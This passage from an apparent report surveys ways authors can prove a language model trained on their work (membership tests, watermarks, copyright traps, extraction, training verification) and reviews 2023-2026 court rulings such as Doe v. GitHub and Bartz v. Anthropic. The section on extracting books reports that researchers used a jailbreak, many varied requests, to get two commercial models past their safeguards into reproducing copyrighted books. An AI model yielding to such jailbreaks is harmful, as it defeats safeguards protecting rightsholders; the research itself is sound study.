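For WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a program that learned which words were typical of each group accounted for the rest. For the scientific papers, the blind test used the years of the works they cited. Even papers from consecutive months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference.

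Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, made the same point by replacing WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia pages they knew the model had never trained on, and keeping the newer pages. Min-K% should have found no difference between the two sets, but it scored an AUC of 0.7. It scored about 0.5 when they compared training pages with unused pages from the same period.

### The best results since 2025

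Those tests might have failed because they used too little compute. In LiRA, a stronger method, the tester trains many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that each text is in the training data of some models and not others. The tester then checks whether the suspect model's loss on a text is more like the losses of the models trained on that text or those of the models that weren't.

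Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to a billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. Using 128 reference models per test, they reached an AUC of 0.699 at best and 0.553 for the largest model. Retraining a model on the same data in a different order could also reverse the result for an individual text.

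Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. But large developers often train on most of their data only once. An outsider also couldn't run LiRA on a commercial model without something close to its training data and the money to train many similar models.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo 2 models, which allows a fairer comparison of the methods that need less computation. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched the training texts and unused texts by vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality. It discarded any supposedly unused text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data.

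The zlib method, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best AUC, at 0.68. Results depended heavily on the type of text. The more effective tests had an average AUC of about 0.9 on two sets of school maths problems, 0.64 on Java code, 0.59 on Python code and 0.50 on academic papers. When the team dropped the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the suspect model further, rewarding it for completing the text correctly. They expected it to learn to reproduce a text from its original training data more easily than a new one. The method requires the model's weights. On a set of Wikipedia pages designed to limit differences in date, it reached an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.506 for an improved version of Min-K%.

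Their higher scores are less convincing. They scored 0.924 on scientific papers, but the unused papers were all newer than the training papers. They scored 0.784 on a set of books with the same problem, where the blind test by Das and colleagues had scored 0.914 without any model.

### 100 right accusations and 95 wrong ones

Suppose a developer trained a model on 500 of 10,000 works, and a test detects 20% of the works it used but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test flags 100 works correctly (20% of 500) and 95 wrongly (1% of 9,500). Despite the low false positive rate, only about 51% of the flagged works were used in training.

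The 20% detection rate in this example is generous. Das and colleagues reviewed results on scientific papers dated only a month apart, and the best test using the model caught 2.5% of training papers at a 1% false-positive rate. With that test, the tester would make 12 or 13 correct accusations and the same 95 wrong ones. For 95% of accusations to be correct at a 20% detection rate, the test could wrongly flag only about one unused work in 1,800.

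The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how many works the developer used. If it had used 5,000 of the 10,000, the original test would make 1,000 correct accusations and only 50 wrong ones. A positive test is therefore more likely to be correct if there is already other evidence that the work was used, such as a training summary that names the author's website.

More fundamentally, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure a false-positive rate, such as the 1% figure, for a commercial model. A tester would have to retrain the model, probably many times, on the same data without the work to see how it would then treat that work. Measuring the error rate on other texts is not a substitute, because the model may be unusually good at predicting this particular work for some reason other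 than having been trained on it.

### Testing many works together

An author with many texts can combine the weak signals from each. Suppose training lowers a text's score by an average of a tenth of the normal spread between texts. With 100 published and 100 unpublished texts, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four, and with 1,000 of each, about one time in 80.

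This is the idea behind dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models. The author supplies published texts that she thinks the developer used, and similar texts that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's loss divides each set in two. It runs 52 membership tests on the first halves to find which tests separate the two sets, and gives those more weight. It then applies the weighted tests to the second halves and calculates how likely the difference between the sets would be by chance.

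Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set called the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each group, the method detected training data in all 20 parts of the Pile and gave no false positives when neither group had been used in training. The threshold was lenient, allowing results that chance would produce one time in ten, but many results were far stronger.

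The two groups in this experiment came from a random split of the same data, but an author's drafts aren't a random sample of her writing. A final version is usually more polished, so a model may predict it better even if it never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues add that publication changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him.

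A programmer who works in public has no private drafts to compare, because she publishes every version of her code in her repository.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version of dataset inference that needs the model's output but not its loss. This version would suit a customer of a commercial service better, but it fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the author's samples.

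### Marks planted before publication

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary publishers added made-up words to their dictionaries, so that they could recognise copies. Similarly, adding a random string to a work before publishing it can help an author tell whether a language model was trained on it.

The author picks the string at random from a large set and later measures the model's loss on every string in the set. If the model never saw her string, that string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. With 10,000 possible strings, hers would come first by luck at most once in 10,000 tries. If she accepts a place among the best k of N strings, the false-positive rate is at most k/N, which she can calculate without knowing anything about the training data. If all 9,500 unused works in the earlier example had contained such strings and only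 first place had counted, the test would have led to about one wrong accusation in total instead of 95.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested watermarks on small models they trained themselves. The watermarks were either random strings or an invisible mark that replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Longer strings were easier to detect, as were strings that appeared in more documents, although detection improved little beyond about 200 documents.

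They then looked for a natural equivalent in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data includes programmers' questions and answers from Stack Exchange, which contain hashes (long strings that look random). They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on newly generated random strings, and could reliably detect a hash once it had appeared about 90 times. Some longer hashes were easy to detect after only 12 appearances, but a hash repeated many times in one document was harder to detect than its count suggested.

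In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted made-up sequences, called traps, into real training data. They worked with the team behind CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They put the traps in thousands of public-domain books, and the model trained on each book twice. Existing membership tests had scored barely above chance on books without traps. The table gives the AUCs for the traps.

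| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Few novelists would repeat a paragraph of nonsense 1,000 times in a book, but a news site could spread the copies across its articles in text that readers can't see. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap this way on a test page, and a web crawler picked it up. A developer could remove such traps by deleting repeated passages, but this is expensive, and most developers remove only duplicate documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes making traps harder to remove by planting slightly different versions instead of exact copies.

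An AUC of 0.748 would be poor evidence against a particular developer. Wei and colleagues' comparison with random alternatives is better because it gives a false-positive rate for the individual case. However, it still requires the model's token probabilities, and it cannot be used for works that are already online without a mark.

A GPL programmer would have to add distinctive text to her code, since the standard licence notice appears in too many projects to identify one. A random string in the comments of every source file might work, unless the model developer's filter deletes header comments. People who copy the code would often copy the string too, so a positive result would show that the model had trained on some copy of her code, but not that the developer had taken it from her repository.

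### Getting the text back out

If a model reproduces a passage from a work word for word, a statistical test is hardly necessary. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that the model was trained on the work if the passage is long enough (roughly two or three sentences), hard to guess, and not contained in the prompt. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

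*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract whole books from four commercial models. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was similar enough to the real text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers used a jailbreak, which got around the models' safeguards by trying many variations of the request. Extraction did not always succeed.

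Failing to make a model reproduce a work is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. They estimated that even the easiest of these texts to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small, but the result shows that a test can detect that a model was trained on a text even when it is impractical to make the model reproduce it.

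Extraction is therefore a better test for widely copied works. Wei and colleagues note that a large newspaper's articles may appear all over the internet, while most authors' works don't. This copying also makes it harder to tell where the developer got the text. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues showed that code assistants reproduce some licensed code, but a short function is more likely than a page of a novel to match an existing work by coincidence.

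### Evidence of use is not attribution

Proof that a developer trained a model on a novel doesn't show that the novel influenced a particular answer. An author who wants to be named when a model uses her work needs evidence of that influence.

If a model's training set is open, people can search it for a particular work. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. It uses infini-gram, the same type of index that Shi and colleagues used to check their unused texts. The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

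An OLMoTrace match proves that the passage was in the training data, which no membership test can do. But a common phrase may match thousands of documents, none of which deserves credit, and a close paraphrase may not match at all. OLMoTrace, like BigCode's search tool for generated code, needs access to the training data, so only the developer could run such a search for a closed model.

Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, define credit by what would have happened without the work. A system may leave a work uncredited only if it would have produced almost the same range of outputs without ever seeing it. Let P be the probability of some set of outputs when the system doesn't credit the work, and Q the probability of the same set if the work had never been in the data. The definition requires that

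P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ and Q ≤ e^ε × P + δ

for every such set, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. If both are zero, the work makes no difference at all.

Some simple systems meet this standard exactly. A support vector machine, for example, can sort points into two groups by drawing the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the points at the edge of the gap affect where the line goes, so the system can credit only those. Livni and colleagues prove results for classifiers of this general kind, not for language models. Checking the definition directly on a language model would mean retraining it without each work in turn. CroissantLLM took 17 days to train on 240 graphics processors, and its training data included thousands of books and a large part of the web.

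*Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no existing technique provides complete and certain attribution. It also notes that the Berne Convention gives authors a right to claim authorship of their work but leaves most of the details to national law. A developer could respect that right for a passage it recognises and still have no way to credit the many works that slightly influenced an answer.

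### What a developer could prove

A developer could settle many of these questions by proving what it trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the developer give a trusted verifier the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier would rerun parts of the training and check that each part led from one saved copy to the next. Another check needs less computation. A model predicts a text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so the verifier can test whether the developer used the data it listed for each stage.

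CroissantLLM's developers, for example, saved its weights every 5,000 steps over a training run of about 200,000 steps, dividing it into about 40 stretches. Rerunning one stretch would take all 240 processors about ten hours, and rerunning all of them would take as much computing as training the model again. If the developers had secretly used a book in only one stretch, a stretch chosen at random would have a one in 40 chance of including it.

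The verifier would also see all the data, which many developers would refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by using cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. Producing one takes far more computing than the training itself. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took several minutes to produce a proof for one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, and CroissantLLM has 130 times as many.

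### Why GPL code in a router is easier to prove

Someone who buys a router can keep its firmware as evidence, but a commercial model stays on the developer's servers. The developer decides whether outsiders can see the token probabilities and may have replaced the model by the time a case reaches court.

Firmware scanners make mistakes too, but an engineer can look at the matching strings and reject a bad match. A membership test produces only a score, and an engineer can't tell from the score alone whether it is wrong.

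In the D-Link case, the Frankfurt court accepted matching strings as proof because the company offered no other explanation for them. An AI developer can usually offer several explanations for a match, for example that the text is predictable, that other people quoted it, or that the model learned the same facts elsewhere. A random mark or a long reproduced passage rules out most of these, so either is much closer to the evidence against D-Link.

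In most American civil cases, the person suing has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. The 51% in the earlier example would just meet that standard, but only if the court accepted that the developer had used 500 of the 10,000 works and that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Nobody can check either figure without the developer's records. Someone who contributed to a shared project would also have to identify her own original work, which Hellwig failed to do in his case against VMware. A test result may be most useful early in a lawsuit, as a reason for the court to order the developer to hand over those records.

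## 2023 to 2026: court rulings on training and licence terms

An author who can prove that a developer trained on her work still has to show that the training breached one of her rights. In the United States, authors have mainly argued that AI developers removed the notices from their works and that copying the works for training infringed their copyright. The argument about notices is closer to a GPL programmer's usual complaint, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court made it much harder to win.

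### The case against Copilot

In November 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. The case is called Doe v. GitHub, and the plaintiffs were eventually listed as Doe 1 to Doe 5. Doe 1 had published code under the MIT licence and Doe 2 under version 3 of the GPL.

The programmers who sued over Copilot didn't claim that training it on their code infringed their copyright. The law firm Skadden (2023) explained that open source licences generally don't restrict how people use code, so the programmers couldn't call training an infringing use. This fits version 3 of the GPL, which puts no conditions on private copies. The programmers objected instead that Copilot reproduced code without the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. Eleven of the licences that GitHub offers its users require all three.

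Their main claim relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and its terms of use. The header of a GPL file usually contains most of these. The section forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission, or to distribute a work knowing that someone has removed it. It applies only if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) explains that Congress was partly responding to a habit of stripping such information from files to save bandwidth.

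For programmers, this law has two advantages over an ordinary copyright claim. They generally don't have to register their code first, and they can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving a loss. The original complaint calculated damages of $9 billion by assuming three violations for each of Copilot's 1.2 million users, at $2,500 per violation.

### Two dismissals over inexact copies

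In his first ruling, in May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many of the claims, including fraud and negligence, but kept those about missing notices and broken licences. The programmers hadn't shown Copilot reproducing any of their own code, so they could ask for an order against future copying but not for damages.

The programmers then produced examples by typing parts of their own code into Copilot. When they entered the first few lines of Doe 2's GPL code, Copilot continued with a version that differed only in a few cosmetic word choices. The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury and that no real user would type such prompts. Tigar rejected both objections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He let Does 1, 2 and 5 seek damages, but not Does 3 and 4, who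 still had no examples.

In the same order, Judge Tigar dismissed the claims about missing notices because the examples weren't exact copies. The programmers revised their complaint, but he dismissed these claims again for the same reason, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Under his reading, changing a few words was enough to defeat a claim about a missing notice, although it would rarely defeat a claim of copyright infringement.

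Other judges disagreed about this requirement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024) lists rulings on both sides. Among those against it, a Texas court found no such requirement in the wording of the law, and a Nevada court thought it would weaken the protection Congress intended. No appeals court had decided the question, so Judge Tigar let the programmers appeal immediately and paused the rest of the case.

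### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed that the programmers could sue, because they faced a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But it upheld the dismissal for a different reason from Tigar's.

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) focused on the words "remove or alter". A person breaks this part of the law by taking a notice off a copy of an existing work. According to the programmers' own complaint, Copilot uses statistical patterns to predict the most likely continuation of a prompt. The court concluded that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, so there was no notice to remove. The claim therefore failed even for the examples that the programmers had called "essentially verbatim".

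The ruling therefore gave no simple answer to the question about identical copies. Suppose a programmer copies the GPL parser from the earlier example, deletes its header and renames two variables. She has removed a notice from an existing copy, and renaming the variables shouldn't protect her from liability. If Copilot generates the same lines, even a perfect match with the original doesn't by itself show that anyone removed a notice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

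The programmers' second theory was that the companies removed notices from the code while preparing it for training. This fits the law more naturally, because a filter that deletes header comments takes notices off existing copies. But the court declined to consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers forfeited the theory by not making it clear enough that they wanted to pursue it.

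### A duty to keep notices or a ban on removing them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the result a big win for internet users and programmers, because the plaintiffs had tried to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). CCIA argues that if a missing notice were enough for liability, any generated code that resembled existing code could lead to a lawsuit. It adds that the law doesn't require a notice on a new work just because it resembles an old one.

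In *Beyond Infringement*, a *Stanford Law Review* note published before the ruling, Bersh (2026) reads section 1202 more broadly. On her reading, anyone who copies a work must also copy its licence or terms of use, so that later users know the terms. The MIT licence and the GPL require something very similar. Authors Alliance (2025), which also supports authors, prefers a narrower rule. It told the Ninth Circuit that the law covers removal only during unlawful copying or distribution of exact copies or large excerpts.

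The court's reading fits the verbs in the law better than Bersh's does. The court's description of Copilot's output as new work is easier to dispute. If a model has memorised a file with its header and reproduces only the code, the output looks a lot like a copy without its notice. To show this, an author would need evidence of what the model had stored, but the complaint described only a tool that predicts likely code.

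### The two contract claims

The appeal didn't affect the programmers' two claims for breach of contract. In the first, they say the companies broke the open source licences by reproducing code without the required notices. In the second, against GitHub alone, they say it sold users' code, which its terms of service didn't allow. Tigar refused to dismiss these claims in 2023 and they survived the later rounds, but no court has decided whether the companies broke either contract. The hold he imposed in September 2024 applied to these claims too, and he can take them up again now that the appeal is over.

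Authors who charge nothing for their code would have trouble proving a loss in the licence claim, as in Jacobsen v. Katzer. The companies can also argue that they never accepted the licences because they didn't need permission to train. That argument is weaker for output, because sending a user a long, recognisable passage of GPL code normally requires permission.

### Notices removed before training

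News publishers have had more success than the programmers with claims about training data. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the Daily News newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue claims that OpenAI had intentionally removed copyright information from their articles. It dismissed the same claim by The New York Times.

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news companies that own more than 400,000 articles, sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it removed authors' names, titles and other information from articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the case that November because the companies hadn't shown a concrete injury. *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the case on 4 December 2026.

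According to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, two of the three judges held that the publishers could sue because OpenAI had allegedly made unauthorised copies of their articles while removing the information. The third judge objected that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the names on. The majority didn't decide whether losing the names was an injury in itself, or whether OpenAI had broken the law.

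Other courts are dealing with similar claims. The day after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing such information (PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). A Californian judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed the information from art used in training, but let the artist try again (Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

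A publisher who proves that a filter removed its notices may still lose if the training was legal, because the law requires the removal to be linked to infringement. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected such a claim against Meta. He had just ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, so removing the notices couldn't have helped or hidden an infringement.

### Fair use and how Anthropic got its books

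American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying is more likely to be fair if it serves a new purpose (a "transformative use") and less likely if the copy replaces the original in the market.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books used to develop Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed the paper copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco considered each kind of copying separately.

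In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on the books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed the scanning, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, whether or not it later used them for training. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, so he didn't rule on that.

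Under the ruling, a developer must obtain its copies legally, which is a much weaker requirement than getting consent. A company can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it even if the novelist objects. The requirement gives a GPL programmer very little protection, because anyone can already download her code legally at no charge.

### Market dilution and a direct competitor

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria reached the same result for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by 13 authors. Unlike Alsup, he thought the main danger was that a model trained on novels can produce huge numbers of competing novels, which could harm the market for the originals even without copying them. He therefore thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

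The 13 authors lost because they presented almost no evidence of this harm. They concentrated on two weaker arguments. The first was that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but tests extracted no more than about 50 words from any book. The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria considered this circular, since they were entitled to the fees only if Meta needed a licence. His ruling bound only those 13 authors and left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

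Market dilution is hard to argue for free software. GPL programmers mostly don't sell copies, so they would have to show some other harm, such as fewer users or contributors. A company that offers its program under the GPL or for a fee, as the owner of MuPDF does, could show harm more easily by pointing to lost sales of commercial licences.

In the third American case, Thomson Reuters sued a direct competitor, ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law. ROSS used material based on these summaries to train its own search tool. A district court rejected ROSS's fair use defence in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit did the same in September 2026.

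The ruling was a setback for the argument that training is always fair use, but ROSS's tool found existing court decisions and didn't generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court expressly distinguished the case from one about generative AI, although copyright lawyers expected people to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The direct competition between ROSS and Westlaw is the part most likely to matter elsewhere. A coding assistant trained on a small parser barely competes with that parser, but one that can write a complete replacement for a commercial library might compete with the library.

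Under these rulings, a developer whose training is fair use doesn't need the GPL's permission, so the licence's conditions never apply. If the training isn't fair use, the developer can still argue that the GPL permitted the private copying. A programmer has a much stronger case when the developer distributes something that contains her code.

### Does a model contain copies?

European courts have looked more closely at whether a model contains copies of the works it trained on. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week of each other.

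Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this claim because the model's weights don't store or reproduce the pictures.

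Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over a few images in which early versions of Stable Diffusion had imitated its watermarks. Like the code models that reproduced memorised licence notices, Stable Diffusion had learned to put a rightsholder's mark on works that weren't the rightsholder's. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

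GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had better evidence. It showed that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The Regional Court of Munich I concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them, even though the copies existed only as numbers spread across the models' weights. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

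OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which had protected LAION in Hamburg. The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover copying to prepare training data. But it ruled that memorising lyrics goes beyond analysing them, so the exception doesn't cover the copies inside the model. OpenAI appealed, and the judgment was not final.

The facts before the two courts were partly different. GEMA could point to particular lyrics that the model reproduced, whereas Getty's remaining claim depended on treating the whole model as a copy, whatever it had memorised. The Munich view could help GPL programmers a good deal if higher courts adopt it. A developer who publishes a model that has memorised a GPL program would be distributing a copy of the program, so the GPL's conditions would apply to at least that part. But the programmer would first have to get the model to reproduce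 her code, which is often impractical for works that aren't widely copied.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of this for all member states in Like Company v. Google. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued after Google's chatbot gave a detailed summary of one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when the chatbot's answer reproduces part of an article. The case was still pending in mid-2026. The answers will matter beyond news because the exception also applies to software and novels.

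### What $1.5 billion paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated books. Statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered would have been between about $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

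The payment is about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. It compensates rightsholders for the pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, but it didn't have to retrain or withdraw any model. The settlement covers only past conduct and doesn't give Anthropic permission for future training. It also doesn't prevent authors from suing over Claude's output.

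No one was paid for most of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Some were duplicates, and many others didn't meet the registration requirements. To qualify for payment, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number (ASIN), and it had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Many foreign authors had never registered their books because their own countries don't require it.

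Programmers would do even worse under these rules because few of them register their code, and a project that changes every day would need new registrations to cover later additions. The BusyBox developers who sued Westinghouse had a registered program, and the court awarded $90,000 for it, about 29 times what Anthropic paid per book. If the program had been unregistered, they would not have been entitled to statutory damages, however useful it was to Westinghouse.

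The Free Software Foundation learned from a notice that it might be entitled to a share of a settlement for *Free as in Freedom*. It responded in March 2026 by asking developers to share their training inputs and models. It said that if it joined such a lawsuit and the court found a violation of its licence, it would ask for users' freedom as compensation.

Moglen made the same choice in the 1990s, when he put source code before damages. But a router manufacturer could usually publish the source code without harming anyone else, because the authors had already allowed everyone to copy it. Anthropic's training inputs include other people's books, and most of their authors have never agreed to let Anthropic distribute copies. The company could meet the foundation's full request only by getting those authors' permission or infringing their rights. Sharing the model, the settings and a list of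 sources would avoid most of this problem.

### Could a court order a developer to withdraw a model?

American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. The New York Times asked for such an order in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, covering any GPT models that incorporate its articles. Outside copyright law, the US Federal Trade Commission had already required Everalbum, a photo storage company, in 2021 to delete face recognition models that it had developed from users' photos without proper consent.

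Everalbum had agreed to that order in a settlement, and its models were useful to far fewer people than a general-purpose language model. Before ordering a company to stop an infringement, an American court considers whether money would be an adequate remedy, how much harm the order would cause each side, and whether the order would serve the public interest. A programmer whose parser makes up a tiny part of a training set would find it very hard to justify shutting down a service that millions of people use. Her case would be stronger if a large share of the training data were illegal, or if the model kept reproducing her code and the developer refused to block it.

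The Munich court has come closest to ordering a change to a large model. It prohibited OpenAI from storing the lyrics in its models or reproducing them, and refused to give it six months to make the necessary changes. A filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, but they would remain in the weights. If the order survives the appeal, OpenAI may have to find a reliable way to remove them, stop offering the affected models in Germany, or buy a licence from GEMA. The last seems most likely, because GEMA's business is selling licences. A similar deal would be harder for GPL code, because a programmer may want users to have the source code, and can't sell OpenAI an exception for the whole program if hundreds of other people own parts of it.

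Withdrawal is also less useful because AI developers replace their models quickly, much as router makers replaced their products. By the time Anthropic settled in 2025, it had replaced the models it was selling when the lawsuit began in 2024. Some models can't be withdrawn because their developers have published the weights. Meta could stop offering Llama, but it couldn't recall the copies others had downloaded.

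A court could more realistically order the developer to leave a work out of the next training run, as BigCode did with code from programmers who opted out. The developer has to prepare new data for that run anyway, so this would cost far less than retraining a finished model. The court could also require the developer to block long copied passages or show the author's notice beside them. The developer would need an accurate way to recognise the work to comply with either order, and neither would give users anything like the source code that a successful GPL case can produce.

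## 2024 to 2026: licences written to bind AI models

A programmer who wins a copyright case against an AI developer is unlikely to get the model or its training data. Several groups have therefore drafted licences that explicitly require developers to provide them. The main problem with these licences is that a developer can ignore them if it can legally use the work without a licence.

### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

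*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026), from Yale's Digital Ethics Center, proposes a licence that extends copyleft from code to generative models trained on it. The licence would treat such a model as a derivative work of the code. The developer would have to publish the model's architecture and training data, according to Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*.

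Shanklin and colleagues expect three benefits from the licence. Programmers would gain some control over how AI developers use their code. Companies would have a reason to build open models, since only open models could use the code. The licence would also discourage "openwashing", in which a company markets a proprietary model as open. They accept that open models are easier to misuse, and want regulation to deal with that.

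Suppose the GPL parser from the earlier example switched to this licence. A developer that trained on the parser and millions of other works would have to publish all of them, including books it has no right to distribute, so the developer would leave the parser out. The licence would have more influence if it covered a lot of valuable code, but a project with hundreds of authors can't easily change its licence.

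inno3, in *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, objects that the licence may reach beyond the program it covers. The Open Source Definition, the usual test of an open source licence, doesn't allow a licence to impose terms on independent works. This objection fails if a model really is a derivative work of its training code, but in June 2026 inno3, a French consultancy, knew of no court that had decided the question.

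The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that Shanklin and colleagues consider their proposed licence legally workable only if training isn't fair use, and two of the three American rulings so far have held that it is.

### Three difficulties with ShareAlike

In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (2024), Szkalej and Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law asked whether the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence could already bind a model under EU law. They found three difficulties.

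The first problem is tracing the use of a work into the finished model. A developer probably copies the work, in the legal sense, when collecting, preparing and labelling the data and when running the training. But Szkalej and Senftleben think the finished model usually contains only numbers that no longer contain any of the author's expression. If so, the author can't use copyright to impose terms on the model.

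Memorisation would change this, because in EU law copying 11 words can be enough to infringe copyright if they reflect the author's creative choices. According to the study, such cases are too rare and too hard to prove to rely on. The study appeared before the Munich court found song lyrics inside OpenAI's models.

The second difficulty is deciding whether a model is an adaptation. The ShareAlike duty covers "adapted material", which the licence defines as material derived from the original in a way that requires permission. A model with no protected traces of the work doesn't fit this definition. Most output doesn't either, because copyright doesn't protect ideas or styles.

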